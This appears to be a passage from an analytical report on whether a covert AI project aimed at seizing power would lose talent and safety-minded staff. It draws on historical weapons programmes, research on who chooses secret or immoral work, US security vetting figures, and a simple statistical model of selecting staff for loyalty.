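The project's scientists also had to consider whether they might destroy the world by accident. In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists were discussing bombs at Berkeley when Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could start a runaway nuclear reaction in the air's nitrogen. Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to take a train to see Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the trip to July 1943, but *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) places it in 1942, as did Hans Bethe, who was at the Berkeley meeting.

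Bethe was the first to check whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. He recalled in an interview in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that he had found the reaction incredibly unlikely, and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. At Los Alamos, Teller then had another physicist, Emil Konopinski, study the problem in more detail. The main argument was that burning air would always lose energy faster than it produced it, so the fire could not spread, even under assumptions deliberately chosen to make it more likely.

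By modern standards this was a limited review. All the reviewers worked for the project, and Teller helped to write the final report, which is dated 1946, a year after the first test. Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other. Scientists at Oak Ridge did so in the 1950s and found the reaction even less likely than the report had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told them directly why the measurements mattered.

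Secrecy also kept the reassurance from reaching some people. According to Bethe, Compton never saw the calculations and went on worrying. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which Compton supposedly gave odds for the disaster. Later accounts give the figure as one in three million, three in a million or three in ten million. Bethe said that Buck had misunderstood and that there was no chance at all. Before the test, the physicist Emilio Segrè asked whether the air was safe and was assured that it was. In the Nuclear Museum's *Enormous Uncertainties*, he recalls that this didn't calm him, because the people who did the calculations could "always make a slip".

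Still, Teller raised a possible catastrophe, the scientific leader took it seriously and two able people checked it. Several things made this possible. The physicists at Berkeley were free to discuss the whole problem. Asking the question didn't cast doubt on Teller's loyalty or the purpose of the project. And the leaders had good reason to want the right answer, because the disaster would have killed them along with everyone else. The scientists who questioned the use of the bomb had only one of these advantages, the freedom to talk among themselves.

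The head of a covert AI project would also have a selfish reason to listen to warnings of disaster, and this is an objection to the fourth link of the argument, about poor decisions. But the physicists could settle the matter with a calculation, and nobody has an equivalent for a frontier model. A safety researcher who called for a long delay on uncertain evidence would be asking for much more patience than Teller needed, and an anxious leader might wonder whether the researcher really wanted to stop the project.

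### Iraq and Libya

Saddam and Gaddafi, by contrast, struggled to find out whether their scientists were making progress. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) reconstructs both programmes from archives and fieldwork. Neither ruler understood nuclear science, and their scientists passed on only selected information.

In 1985 Iraq's leading nuclear scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990, without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody was willing to tell him. When they could no longer hide the delay, they blamed another agency. This was a mistake, because Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel ran that agency, and Saddam put him in charge of the weapons programme. In the autumn of 1990 Kamel falsely told Saddam that Iraq was about to acquire the bomb.

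Saddam's preference for loyalty over skill does not explain all of these problems. Kamel's appointment fits that explanation, but the programme was already in trouble by then. Saddam, like Stalin, also kept an able man whose loyalty he doubted. The regime had jailed Jafar Dhia Jafar, the programme's leading scientist, in 1980 after he spoke up for an arrested colleague, and then released him to work on the bomb.

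Another explanation is management. McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, debate *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), in which the political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that nuclear projects succeed when leaders respect scientists' professional independence. Leaders do this by giving scientists enough resources, letting them control their own work and winning their commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. All seven states that tried to build a bomb between the 1940s and 1960s succeeded, taking seven years on average. Of the ten that have tried since 1970, only three had succeeded when Hymans wrote, taking 17 years on average. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the early group included most of the world's great powers and the later group included Iran, whose programme was still going.

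Gaurav Kampani, one of the reviewers, points out that Saddam mostly left his scientists alone between 1981 and 1987, and that they still achieved little. Kampani blames Iraq's weak industry, its shortage of skilled staff and Jafar, who restricted discussion between different parts of the programme. If so, Iraq compartmentalised the same kind of staff whom Oppenheimer had allowed to talk to each other.

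Scholars also disagree about Kamel. Hymans thinks Kamel's control stifled the programme. Braut-Hegghammer finds that it began to make some progress after the reorganisation, partly because Kamel ignored Saddam's rule against seeking help abroad. She thinks Iraq would probably have had a bomb by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. On that view, a brutal relative of the ruler came close to running a successful project.

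Libya never came close to building a nuclear weapon. Gaddafi had dismantled most of the country's institutions in the 1970s, and there were too few scientists to replace those who didn't come to work. The government hired foreigners, including many Egyptians, some of whom went on strike in 1977 during a conflict between Egypt and Libya and apparently won better conditions. Staff left expensive equipment in its boxes because they feared the unreliable electricity supply would ruin it. Libya is poor evidence about loyalty screening because a ruler who couldn't dismiss absentees was hardly in a position to reject able people for disloyalty.

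Kampani notes that leaders without technical knowledge always struggle to judge their experts, and that secrecy makes this worse by keeping a programme away from the institutions that would normally check it. The head of a covert AI project would face the same difficulty unless they were also an expert.

### A sect's own scientists

Aum Shinrikyo comes closest to a project staffed by pure loyalists, since it gave its technical work to followers. The fullest study is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011). Its researchers interviewed key members of the sect, some of them on death row in Japan, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

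The sect chose its chemists and biologists from among its own members, but only the chemical programme produced a weapon that killed people, so loyalty cannot explain the difference. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, suggests that someone with the right training can follow established methods in chemistry, while biology needs a practical feel that comes from laboratory experience. A sect that recruits only believers may find a few with suitable degrees, but it is much less likely to find one with years of practice in exactly the right field.

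Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, adds that repeated failures did not discourage the sect. Believers working on a project may treat failure as a reason to try harder rather than as evidence that the work is beyond them. Much of the engineering in an AI project uses widely known methods, so a loyal team might do it adequately. Methods for making sure that a new system has the intended aims are much less settled, so a shortage of experienced people would be more serious there.

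### Known cases and missing ones

The Manhattan Project is strong evidence that a secret project can attract and keep some of the world's best scientists. But it had advantages that an illegitimate project would lack. The country was at war, and most of the scientists who knew the project's aim approved of it. Most members of Congress knew nothing about the project, but in 1944 officials briefed seven congressional leaders from both parties, who promised to find the money and keep the secret. The head of a project that intended to seize power could not ask those leaders for help.

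Some distrustful rulers did get the bomb, including Stalin and Mao. In Kampani's view, Mao's scientists faced more political interference than Iraq's, yet they built a bomb by 1964. Hymans gives much of the credit to Nie Rongzhen, the general who ran the Chinese programme and found ways to protect its staff. Stalin and Mao could also draw on far more scientists and industry than Saddam or Gaddafi. Braut-Hegghammer concludes in *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons* that dictators who concentrate power in their own hands are more likely to seek the bomb and less likely to get it.

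On this evidence, secrecy alone does not drive away talent, and even a suspicious ruler may keep experts he badly needs. The failures are more clearly linked to weak institutions and bad information than to deliberate hiring of mediocre people. They give more support to the claim that closed groups make worse decisions than to the claim that such groups cannot hire able staff.

Five cases can't prove either claim, and they aren't a random sample. Historians know about the Manhattan Project because the US government announced it, about Iraq's programme because inspectors arrived after a lost war, and about Aum's because the police arrested its members. The record would omit a small project that achieved its aim unnoticed, or one that collapsed before outsiders heard of it. Missing successes would make secret projects look less capable than they are and missing failures would make them look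 more capable, but nobody knows which group is larger.

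## Who volunteers for secret or disreputable work

People select themselves into or out of secret or disreputable work before anyone screens them for loyalty. Some stay away because they think the work is wrong. Others accept unpleasant work because they have few other ways to get ahead. Some are drawn to the work itself, for example because they enjoy power over others or believe in the cause.

These channels affect staff quality differently. Career pressure brings in people who have done badly elsewhere, so it should lower average ability. Moral distaste keeps out scrupulous people, who may be no more able than anyone else. A taste for the work could raise average ability if the cause appeals to gifted people.

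### Argentina's stalled officers

The most detailed evidence on career pressure comes from the military dictatorship that ruled Argentina from 1976 to 1983. Its most powerful secret police unit, the army's Intelligence Battalion 601, directed the surveillance, kidnapping and murder of thousands of people. For *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, Scharpf and Gläßel assembled the career records of 4,287 army officers, the whole pool from which the battalion recruited. Of these officers, 152 (about 3.5%) served in the battalion.

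Scharpf and Gläßel measured early performance by an officer's place in his graduating class at the military academy, on a scale from 0 for the best cadet to 100 for the worst:

graduation rank = (place − 1)/(class size − 1) × 100.

A cadet who came 26th in a class of 101 would score 25. Academic work and military leadership counted for roughly 80% of the final grade, and sport and discipline for the rest. A poor result could hurt an officer for decades. It reduced his chance of advanced training, which he needed for the top ranks, and the army forced out officers it had repeatedly passed over for promotion.

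An infantry officer with an otherwise average background had a 2.5% chance of serving in the battalion if he graduated top of his class and a 9% chance if he graduated last. The result held after Scharpf and Gläßel adjusted for differences such as age, branch of the army and literacy in the officer's home province. Even so, 91% of officers at the very bottom never joined, so "dominate" is a strong word. Class rank was one of several influences, and officers who had trained under earlier military governments were also more likely to join.

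Joining the battalion helped officers' careers. Scharpf and Gläßel compared its members with officers from the same classes who had similar academy results but never joined. Members stayed in the army 16 months longer on average and retired at higher ranks, with better pay and pensions. In a summary of the work, they note that the weakest graduates gained the most. The true gain may have been larger, because several officers involved in the repression faced discharge after the junta fell.

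Inside the battalion, officers with poor academy results were more likely to start in the department that carried out the kidnappings. Academy results no longer predicted who won promotion, perhaps because commanders with weak records preferred subordinates who wouldn't outshine them. But finding no link among only 152 members is weak evidence that there was none.

More importantly for the question of self-selection, the study's records show who served but not who applied. Officers could ask each year to join a particular unit, but the general staff decided. Weaker graduates may have volunteered more often, the staff may have preferred them, or other commanders may have kept their best people. The rewards make volunteering plausible, but only a list of rejected applicants could distinguish between these explanations.

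### Detours and coups

Gläßel and Scharpf extended this work in a 2026 book, *Making a Career in Dictatorship*. They call service in a repressive unit "detouring", because it lets a stalled officer get around the ordinary promotion system. The book adds a second response to a stalled career, "forcing", in which the officer joins a plot against the ruler in the hope of a better career under the next one.

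As the political scientist Austin Matthews summarises in his review of the book, underachievers rebel when they have no other way to advance, and overachievers rebel when the regime systematically favours colleagues responsible for more violence. In *The Secret Police Playbook*, their own account of the book, Gläßel and Scharpf warn that a leader who rapidly promotes people whose careers had stalled also threatens those who had been doing well. A ruler who recruits desperate people may therefore keep their loyalty only as long as the promotions continue.

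The evidence from other regimes is thinner. The Soviet secret police of the 1930s deliberately recruited people with poor formal skills, often with no more than primary schooling, according to The New York Times' *Actually, Democracy Dies in H.R* (2026). Many commanders of the Einsatzgruppen, the Nazi killing squads in Eastern Europe, had a weakness in their record, such as past disciplinary trouble or a lack of police experience.

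But few of those commanders were dull. DW's *Hitler's henchmen killed for promotions and recognition* (2026) lists lawyers, professors, art historians, dentists and a pastor among them, and also Waldemar Klingelhöfer, a former opera singer who ordered and carried out many executions. Scharpf explains in University Post's *What do PhD students and ICE agents have in common?* that Germany before Hitler had more graduates than jobs for them, so educated, ambitious people were willing to serve the new regime. Career pressure can therefore affect even very able people when there are too few jobs.

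Historians have no German dataset comparable to the Argentine one, and in individual biographies ambition is hard to separate from belief. Klingelhöfer joined an antisemitic association in 1920, and Nazi leaders personally selected commanders like him. Matthews was not persuaded that the Argentine findings apply to Germany, the Soviet Union or Gambia, the book's other main case.

Gläßel and Scharpf also see the conditions for detouring in the rapid expansion of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which has offered $50,000 signing bonuses and cut training from 13 weeks to 6. They acknowledge that no systematic public data exists on who is joining, so their view of the agency's staff remains a prediction.

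### What people charge for work they think is wrong

If enough people refuse a job on moral grounds, employers should have to pay more to fill it, and the people who take it should be those who mind it least. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, tested both predictions in Switzerland.

Researchers asked people to rate how immoral various industries were, then compared the ratings with pay in a national survey. Industries rated one standard deviation more immoral paid about 15% more, after adjustment for differences such as workers' experience and managerial duties. When research assistants who didn't know the study's purpose chose the industries, the premium was 7% or 9%, depending on who gave the ratings. Industries such as lending and arms manufacturing may pay well for other reasons, so these figures can't show that perceived immorality caused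 the higher pay.

Schneider and colleagues ran two laboratory experiments that provide a better test. Participants first played a game in which they privately saw a die roll and could earn more by reporting a higher number. A lie could cost another person money and hurt a good cause. The researchers separated people who lied for their own gain from everyone else. Groups of six then competed for paid work over many rounds by stating the wage they wanted, and everyone could see who took the jobs.

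In the first experiment, the immoral job was to give a client dishonest advice that cost the client money and reduced a donation to treat children with malaria. In the second, workers had to spread a false claim about gun deaths and move money from a gun safety group to the National Rifle Association, a group most participants disliked.

| | Dishonest advice | Gun job |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including those offered other jobs | 240 | 354 |
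| How often people who had lied for gain offered to do it | 90.6% | 96.8% |
| How often everyone else offered to do it | 61.6% | 79.4% |
| Lead of the liars in how often they got the work | 26.6 points | 21.5 points |

When the work was harmless, the two groups offered to do it about equally often. Pay for honest advice settled near 2.9 francs a round. Dishonest advice paid about 2.6 francs more, which nearly doubled the wage. This premium persisted even though the people who refused could watch others earn it each round.

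Participants in the second experiment faced a choice close to one that a safety-minded researcher might face about whether to join a bad project to make it less harmful. Refusing the job could not reduce the harm, because computerized workers took any job that no person wanted. But people who took it could give up 0.2 francs of their pay to shift less money to the gun lobby, so someone who cared only about results had a good reason to accept. Yet the more honest participants avoided the job more often than the liars did. One person left the session and gave up substantial earnings, knowing that this would not change the donations.

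So people may stay out of work they find immoral even when they could do some good by taking it. The people who stayed out were also the most likely to have done that good. Across the gun job and a reversed version that helped the safety group, the more honest workers made the small sacrifice 40% of the time, compared with 16% for the liars.

Workers made the sacrifice 17 percentage points more often in the immoral job than in the reversed one, although the immoral job had attracted more liars. Schneider and colleagues had predicted the opposite. When they controlled for wages, the gap shrank to about 10 points and was no longer statistically significant, so higher pay may have made generosity easier. Workers may also have wanted to ease their consciences. Either way, a staff that has lost many of its more scrupulous members may still contain people who try to limit the damage.

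The skew was also moderate. People who had lied for gain made up 27.5% of participants in the first experiment and, at the employment rates the study found, would make up about 37% of those doing the dishonest work in a typical round. Most of the more honest participants were willing to do it at some price. But the stakes were a few francs and a small donation, and many people who would give bad advice in a laboratory would presumably refuse to help overthrow a government.

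### The reputation of the employer

Government work can attract less honest people in one country and more honest people in another. Hanna and Wang (2017) gave university students in Bangalore, India, a task with dice and found that those who appeared to cheat were more likely to want a government job. Barfort and colleagues (2019) found the reverse in Denmark, where the more honest students were more likely to want to work for the state.

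Denmark has far less corruption than India. A dishonest Indian student might expect a government post to bring bribes, while a dishonest Dane who wanted money would do better in a private company. Both studies are about the jobs students wanted, which not all of them will have got. But they suggest that people respond to what they expect to find in an organisation, perhaps more than to its official purpose.

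If a project begins lawfully and its leadership later changes, its staff would have joined because of its earlier reputation, so self-selection would not have screened out likely objectors.

A few words in an advertisement can change who applies. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students playing guards abused students playing prisoners, and Philip Zimbardo, who ran the experiment, blamed the situation more than the students' characters. In *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment*, Carnahan and McFarland (2007) placed almost the same newspaper advertisement that had recruited those students, and a second version without the words "of prison life". People who volunteered for the prison study scored higher on aggressiveness, authoritarianism, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) than those who answered the second version.

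This doesn't show that the volunteers' personalities caused the abuse in 1971. Zimbardo randomly assigned students to be guards or prisoners, so self-selection can't explain why the two groups behaved differently, though it might explain why the guards were harsher than other students would have been. After Zimbardo and a colleague criticised the study, McFarland and Carnahan replied in *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants* (2009) that the prison experiment had not sufficiently accounted for who volunteers and whom the organisers choose.

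According to The Psychologist, the researchers also suggested that similar people who seek out the same situation may weaken one another's restraint. If so, the group could behave worse than one would expect from its members' individual test scores. The study measured personality, not skill, so it is not evidence that people drawn to disreputable work are bad at it.

### Gifted believers

A secret project with a grand purpose might instead attract unusually able people. The Manhattan Project did, and some of its scientists stayed mainly out of curiosity. Research on ordinary employers also shows that a purpose can help recruitment. Schneider and colleagues cite an experiment by Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) in which a firm that advertised its work as socially oriented received substantially more applications. They also cite a study of pay. *The Sustainability Wage Gap* (Krueger, Metzger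 and Wu, 2023) found that firms with better environmental ratings pay less for the same occupation, presumably because some people accept lower pay for work they value.

In the gun experiment, however, the more honest participants were no keener than the liars to do the job that helped the safety group, and that job paid about the same as harmless work. This is weak evidence against the idea that a great cause attracts talent, because the job only moved a small donation in a laboratory. It does suggest that the attraction of good work and the distaste for bad work can differ greatly in strength.

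Gifted people could join a covert project because they believe in its stated purpose, even if its real purpose would horrify them. People who believe in the real purpose would be safer to employ, but there would be fewer of them, and a small following may lack a rare skill, as Aum Shinrikyo's did in biology.

Intelligence agencies would be a natural place to test which effect is stronger, but their staff records are secret. Scharpf and Gläßel suggest, without offering data, that career pressure might also affect agencies in democracies, because successful officers could avoid assignments such as mass surveillance or harsh interrogation while struggling ones could not refuse them. They also expect secret police work to attract more high performers in stable, less violent regimes, where it is less gruelling.

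Evidence from companies is mostly anecdotal. Schneider and colleagues cite a CNBC report that Facebook struggled to attract top talent after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of users. Tobacco companies have told investors that their image makes recruitment harder. In both cases the public knew what the company had done, whereas a covert project would try to prevent that.

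### Which channel could reach an AI laboratory

Scharpf believes that career pressure also works in companies, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Banal but brutal* (2026). But leading AI researchers have other employers competing for them, unlike officers whose careers have stalled. Many people would also love to work on a frontier model, whereas Argentine officers with good prospects had strong reasons to avoid Battalion 601. The Argentine result is therefore poor evidence that a covert AI project would fill up with weak researchers.

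Career pressure could still affect the people around them. An engineer rejected by the best-known companies might accept odd conditions for a first chance to work at the frontier. If hiring collapsed, perhaps because AI systems had taken over much of the work, even excellent researchers could end up in the position of Germany's unemployed graduates. Such recruits would have a strong reason to please the head of the project. They might also turn against the head if their promotions stopped, and exposing the project would be much easier than staging a coup.

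Moral distaste is the mechanism most likely to carry over to covert projects, because it doesn't depend on a lack of other jobs. Good alternatives should make it stronger, since people who have them give up less by refusing. But the participants in Zurich knew exactly what they would have to do. Applicants to a covert project could react only to what they could see, such as the reputation of its head or a refusal to explain what the work was for. Any further distaste would come after they joined and learned more, and would lead to resignations and leaks rather than fewer applications.

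High pay would not fully solve the problem either. A rich project could easily afford a premium of 15%, or even 100%, and would fill more posts by paying it. But the first people to accept would tend to be those with the fewest scruples, and none of these experiments tested whether such people are worse at finding faults in an AI system. The evidence gives some support to the second link of the argument, that avoiding objectors shrinks and skews the pool of talent. For the third link, that the people lost are disproportionately safety-minded, the only support is the finding that scrupulous workers were more willing to pay to reduce harm.

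Two studies could provide better evidence. An economist with records of job offers to AI researchers could compare the earlier work of those who accepted with that of those who refused, much as Scharpf and Gläßel used class rank, and could check whether refusals rose after bad news about an employer. A survey could also show AI researchers pairs of hypothetical job offers that differed in pay, secrecy and stated purpose. If safety researchers demanded a much larger pay premium to take the secretive job than equally accomplished colleagues did, that would be direct evidence for the third link. If both groups demanded the same premium, self-selection would make a covert project smaller or more expensive without making its staff less concerned with safety.

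## What vetting removes from the talent pool

Some people avoid secret work by choice. Vetting, or checking people before giving them access to something sensitive, removes others who would have taken the job. The best-documented form is the US security clearance, which people need to see classified information. It mainly screens out spies and careless people, whereas a covert project would screen out people who might object to its plan. But the US government publishes figures on clearances, and no comparable figures are published for covert projects.

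### What investigators look for

An applicant for a clearance fills in a long form about their past. Investigators check the answers, and an official called an adjudicator decides whether to trust the applicant. The adjudicator works from 13 guidelines on matters such as debt, crime, drugs, alcohol, foreign ties and allegiance to the United States. According to Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, the adjudicator also considers how serious a problem was, how long ago it happened and how likely it is to recur. A problem doesn't automatically lead to refusal, but the adjudicator has to resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

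The only published breakdown of reasons for refusal covers 486 contractor employees whom the Defense Department turned down in 2017. Money was a factor in 378 cases, personal conduct (which includes lying on the form) in 102, drugs in 66 and foreign influence in 33. Allegiance to the United States is not on the list. The sample isn't typical, because all 486 had already received an interim decision.

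Debt matters in a clearance check because a person who needs money may be easier to bribe. The check is therefore a reasonable way to detect someone like the greedy vizier in Egorov and Sonin's model, but a poor way to detect an objector. An engineer with sound finances who would report a crime whatever the consequences should pass without difficulty.

### Months of waiting

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles most of this vetting. DCSA (2025) reports that it completed more than 2.6 million background investigations in the 2025 financial year. It also kept about 4.18 million people under continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check official records for new problems.

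Top Secret clearances took an average of 206 days in early 2025, against a goal of 114, according to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony to Congress from its auditor, the Government Accountability Office. The average excludes the slowest tenth of cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, which uses the same method, shows the wait for the most sensitive posts rose to 220 days in the summer of 2025, then fell to 148 in early 2026. The target is now 75 days.

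The average wait is much longer when the slowest cases are included. For contractors' staff, ClearanceJobs gives a 2026 average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret clearance, the level below. Adjudication, which follows the investigation, took more than half of the 243 days.

About 80% of people can start work before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, although only about half of the agencies had supplied data. The delay is worse for someone whose job consists of reading classified material, and an AI researcher with several other offers may not wait eight months for an answer.

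### Few refusals and unreliable figures

The government does not publish a separate refusal rate for clearances. Jones found that the Defense Department's adjudicators closed 836,461 cases in the 2021 financial year and recorded 1,810 refusals and withdrawals of clearances, or 0.22%. The total includes checks unrelated to clearances, so the percentage gives only a rough idea of the scale.

Intelligence agencies have reported much higher rates. In the 2015 financial year, the last for which the government named agencies, the CIA refused 8.5% of new applicants and the National Security Agency (NSA) 6.1%, while the FBI refused 0.1%. A year earlier, the NSA refused 9.2% and the CIA 6.5%, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (2015).

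The FBI isn't necessarily more trusting than the CIA, because it may drop an applicant at an earlier check on general suitability, which it does not count as refusing a clearance. The underlying data are also poor. GAO examined a sample of the clearance data that agencies had submitted and found more than 60% of it unreliable. One agency had reported deciding 839 Top Secret cases for contractors in three months, but its case files showed 142.

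Even so, none of these refusal rates reaches 10%. If refusals were the only loss, vetting would barely shrink the pool of talent.

### People who can't apply

Citizenship requirements rule out far more AI researchers than refusals do. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) studied how the government could bring in outside experts during an AI emergency. Much of the work would require clearances that only US citizens can get, which excludes a significant portion of the AI experts in the country.

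The size of that portion is uncertain because the available studies record where researchers were born and educated, not their citizenship. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad.

More recent evidence comes from NeurIPS, the largest AI conference. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that among 2019 NeurIPS authors at American institutions, 31% had earned their first degree in the United States and 27% in China. The Economist repeated the analysis for the December 2025 conference and found about 35% for each country. So roughly two-thirds of these researchers probably began their studies abroad.

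Conference papers may overstate the share of Chinese researchers at the companies that build frontier models, since those companies publish less and less. The Economist also looked at 483 people whom OpenAI credited with work on GPT-5 and found that 15% had a degree from a Chinese institution. The list included designers and marketing staff, so the 15% figure probably understates the share among researchers. A leaked staff list from Meta's "superintelligence" laboratory described half of its researchers as being from China.

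Many people born abroad later become citizens. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who had worked in the United States in 2019 and found 87 still there six years later, long enough for some to have naturalised. The best evidence on citizenship itself concerns new graduates. The Biden White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that people without US citizenship made up nearly half of those earning doctorates in fields relevant to AI. A project that needed clearances would lose about half of that group at the outset.

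A covert project inside a government agency would probably have to follow this restriction on hiring foreigners. The head of a project inside a company could hire them freely, and might even prefer people whose visas depended on their jobs.

### People who never apply

Nobody counts the people whom vetting deters. The Performance Accountability Council, which runs the government's vetting reform, admits that many qualified candidates have given up on government work to avoid the process, but gives no number.

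Drug rules probably deter some AI researchers. The Institute for Law & AI warns that they may disqualify or discourage applicants from places like Silicon Valley, where drug use is more common. ClearanceJobs reports that refusals over drugs usually involve people who hid their use or said they intended to continue. Honest applicants who have stopped may therefore have a better chance than they think, and the rules may exclude more people by discouraging them from applying than by disqualifying them.

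Suspicion can also deter people who would pass vetting. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Prosecutors had charged several Chinese researchers in prominent cases, many of which later collapsed. A naturalised citizen with parents in Shanghai is eligible for a clearance but may not want to spend months answering questions about them. Some researchers no longer come to the United States. According to a Stanford University report quoted in Fortune (2026), the flow of AI experts into the country is slowing dramatically. Vetting is at most one reason for the slowdown.

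Unlike the participants in the Swiss experiments on immoral work, people who avoid vetting because of drug use or foreign relatives are not choosing on moral grounds. Their absence shrinks the pool, but there is no obvious reason it should make the remaining staff less scrupulous.

### Vetting inside AI companies

AI companies are starting to vet their staff more like intelligence agencies do. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation from November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and controls access to parts of its offices. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees, and says it vets personnel strictly. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building that houses its most advanced research.

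The US government has been inconsistent about foreign staff. In June 2026 it told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it shut off both models worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The government lifted the order on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation. Just Security also cites a report that officials had considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models until the industry objected.

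A presidential memorandum issued a week before that order was more welcoming. It gave agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies, which could include help with vetting, according to Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI*. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), it also called for a reserve of top experts from outside government. The Institute for Law & AI had proposed a similar reserve seven months earlier, whose members would get their clearances before any emergency. That proposal would address the delay but not the citizenship rule.

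Just Security argues for matching the checks to the harm an employee could do. Most staff would need only an immigration status check and a search of official watch lists. People who use unreleased models, or who test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, would face questions about their foreign contacts. The strictest checks would apply to the few who could copy a model or switch off its safeguards.

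This approach is sensible, but it would often subject safety researchers to closer scrutiny than engineers who build ordinary products, because testing models for dangerous abilities is safety work. According to Just Security, companies may have to exclude Chinese nationals from some weapons-related tests, because military export law makes a licence almost impossible to get. A lawful project can therefore lose safety staff faster than other staff, even if it doesn't screen anyone for their principles.

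### The cost of a smaller pool

Simple arithmetic shows roughly how much these losses matter. Suppose that researchers' ability follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which most people are near the average and very few are far from it. The standard deviation measures how spread out people are. On a typical IQ test, the average is 100 and one standard deviation is 15 points.

The more people an employer can choose from, the better the best of them is likely to be.

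| People to choose from | Expected ability of the best one, in standard deviations above the average |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.85 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 500 | 3.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

Cutting the pool from 1,000 people to 100 lowers the expected ability of the best person by 0.73 standard deviations. On the IQ scale, that is a drop from about 149 to 138, so an employer who loses nine-tenths of the candidates still gets someone very good.

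A citizenship rule might exclude half of the 1,000, which would lower the figure by 0.20. Refusing 8.5%, as the CIA did, would lower it by less than 0.03.

Vetting weakens a team more than a single appointment, because the employer has to go further down the list to fill a team. The ten best candidates out of 1,000 would average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, but the ten best out of 100 would average only about 1.7.

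These figures are based on the assumptions that the employer can recognise the best people and that the missing candidates are no better or worse than the rest. The second assumption may well be wrong for a project that selects people for loyalty.

### The cost of a skewed pool

Suppose the head of a project keeps only the most loyal tenth of the candidates. If loyalty follows a bell curve, this group will on average be 1.755 standard deviations more loyal than the average candidate. The group's average on any other quality depends on how closely that quality is related to loyalty.

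A correlation measures that relationship on a scale from −1 to 1. At −0.3, people who are one standard deviation more loyal than average tend to be 0.3 standard deviations below average in the other trait, which might be concern about AI safety. The loss from keeping the most loyal tenth is then

0.3 × 1.755 = 0.53 standard deviations.

Only about three in ten of the people who remained would be more concerned about safety than the average candidate. If loyalty and concern for safety were uncorrelated, the group would be just as concerned about safety as before, however strictly its head selected for loyalty.

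The loss also depends on how many people the project keeps. The table shows how far the other trait's average falls, again in standard deviations.

| Share of candidates kept | Correlation of 0 | Correlation of −0.1 | Correlation of −0.3 | Correlation of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most loyal 90% | 0 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Most loyal 50% | 0 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Most loyal 10% | 0 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.88 |

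A fall of 0.53 standard deviations in the average greatly reduces the number of people at the extreme. Of 1,000 candidates, about 23 should be at least two standard deviations above average in their concern about safety. These are the people most likely to insist on an awkward test. Choosing 100 candidates at random would keep about two of them. If loyalty and concern about safety have a correlation of −0.3, choosing the 100 most loyal would keep 0.4 on average, so the project would probably have none.

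The same calculation applies to skill. If ability and loyalty correlated at −0.3, the most able of the 100 most loyal candidates would be about 1.9 standard deviations above average in ability, compared with 2.51 after a random cut and 3.24 with no cut.

No one has measured either correlation for AI staff. The figure of −0.3 is an illustration, and the true correlation could be zero or positive. If it were positive, selecting for loyalty would leave the project with more safety-minded people than a random cut would. The third link of the argument about covert AI projects therefore depends on evidence about who would object, which the arithmetic doesn't provide.

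### When the test is wrong

The head of a project can't observe loyalty directly, so any test for it will pass some people who later object and reject some who would have stayed.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants would object if they learned what a project was for. The numbers below are invented, but any imperfect test forces this kind of choice.

| | Lenient test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Objectors it catches | 80% | 95% |
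| Other applicants it wrongly rejects | 20% | 50% |
| Objectors who pass | 20 | 5 |
| People rejected who would have stayed | 180 | 450 |
| Chance that a random team of 50 from those who pass includes an objector | 76% | 44% |

The strict test rejects half of the people who would have been loyal, and the project still has a 44% chance of hiring someone who might expose it. A worried project leader could tighten the test again, but that would shrink the pool further.

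A covert project also has trouble designing a good test, because whether applicants would object depends on its real aim, and its head can't ask them about that aim without revealing it. The head would have to rely on indirect signs, such as an interest in ethics or a record of criticising employers, and would reject many people who would have kept the secret.

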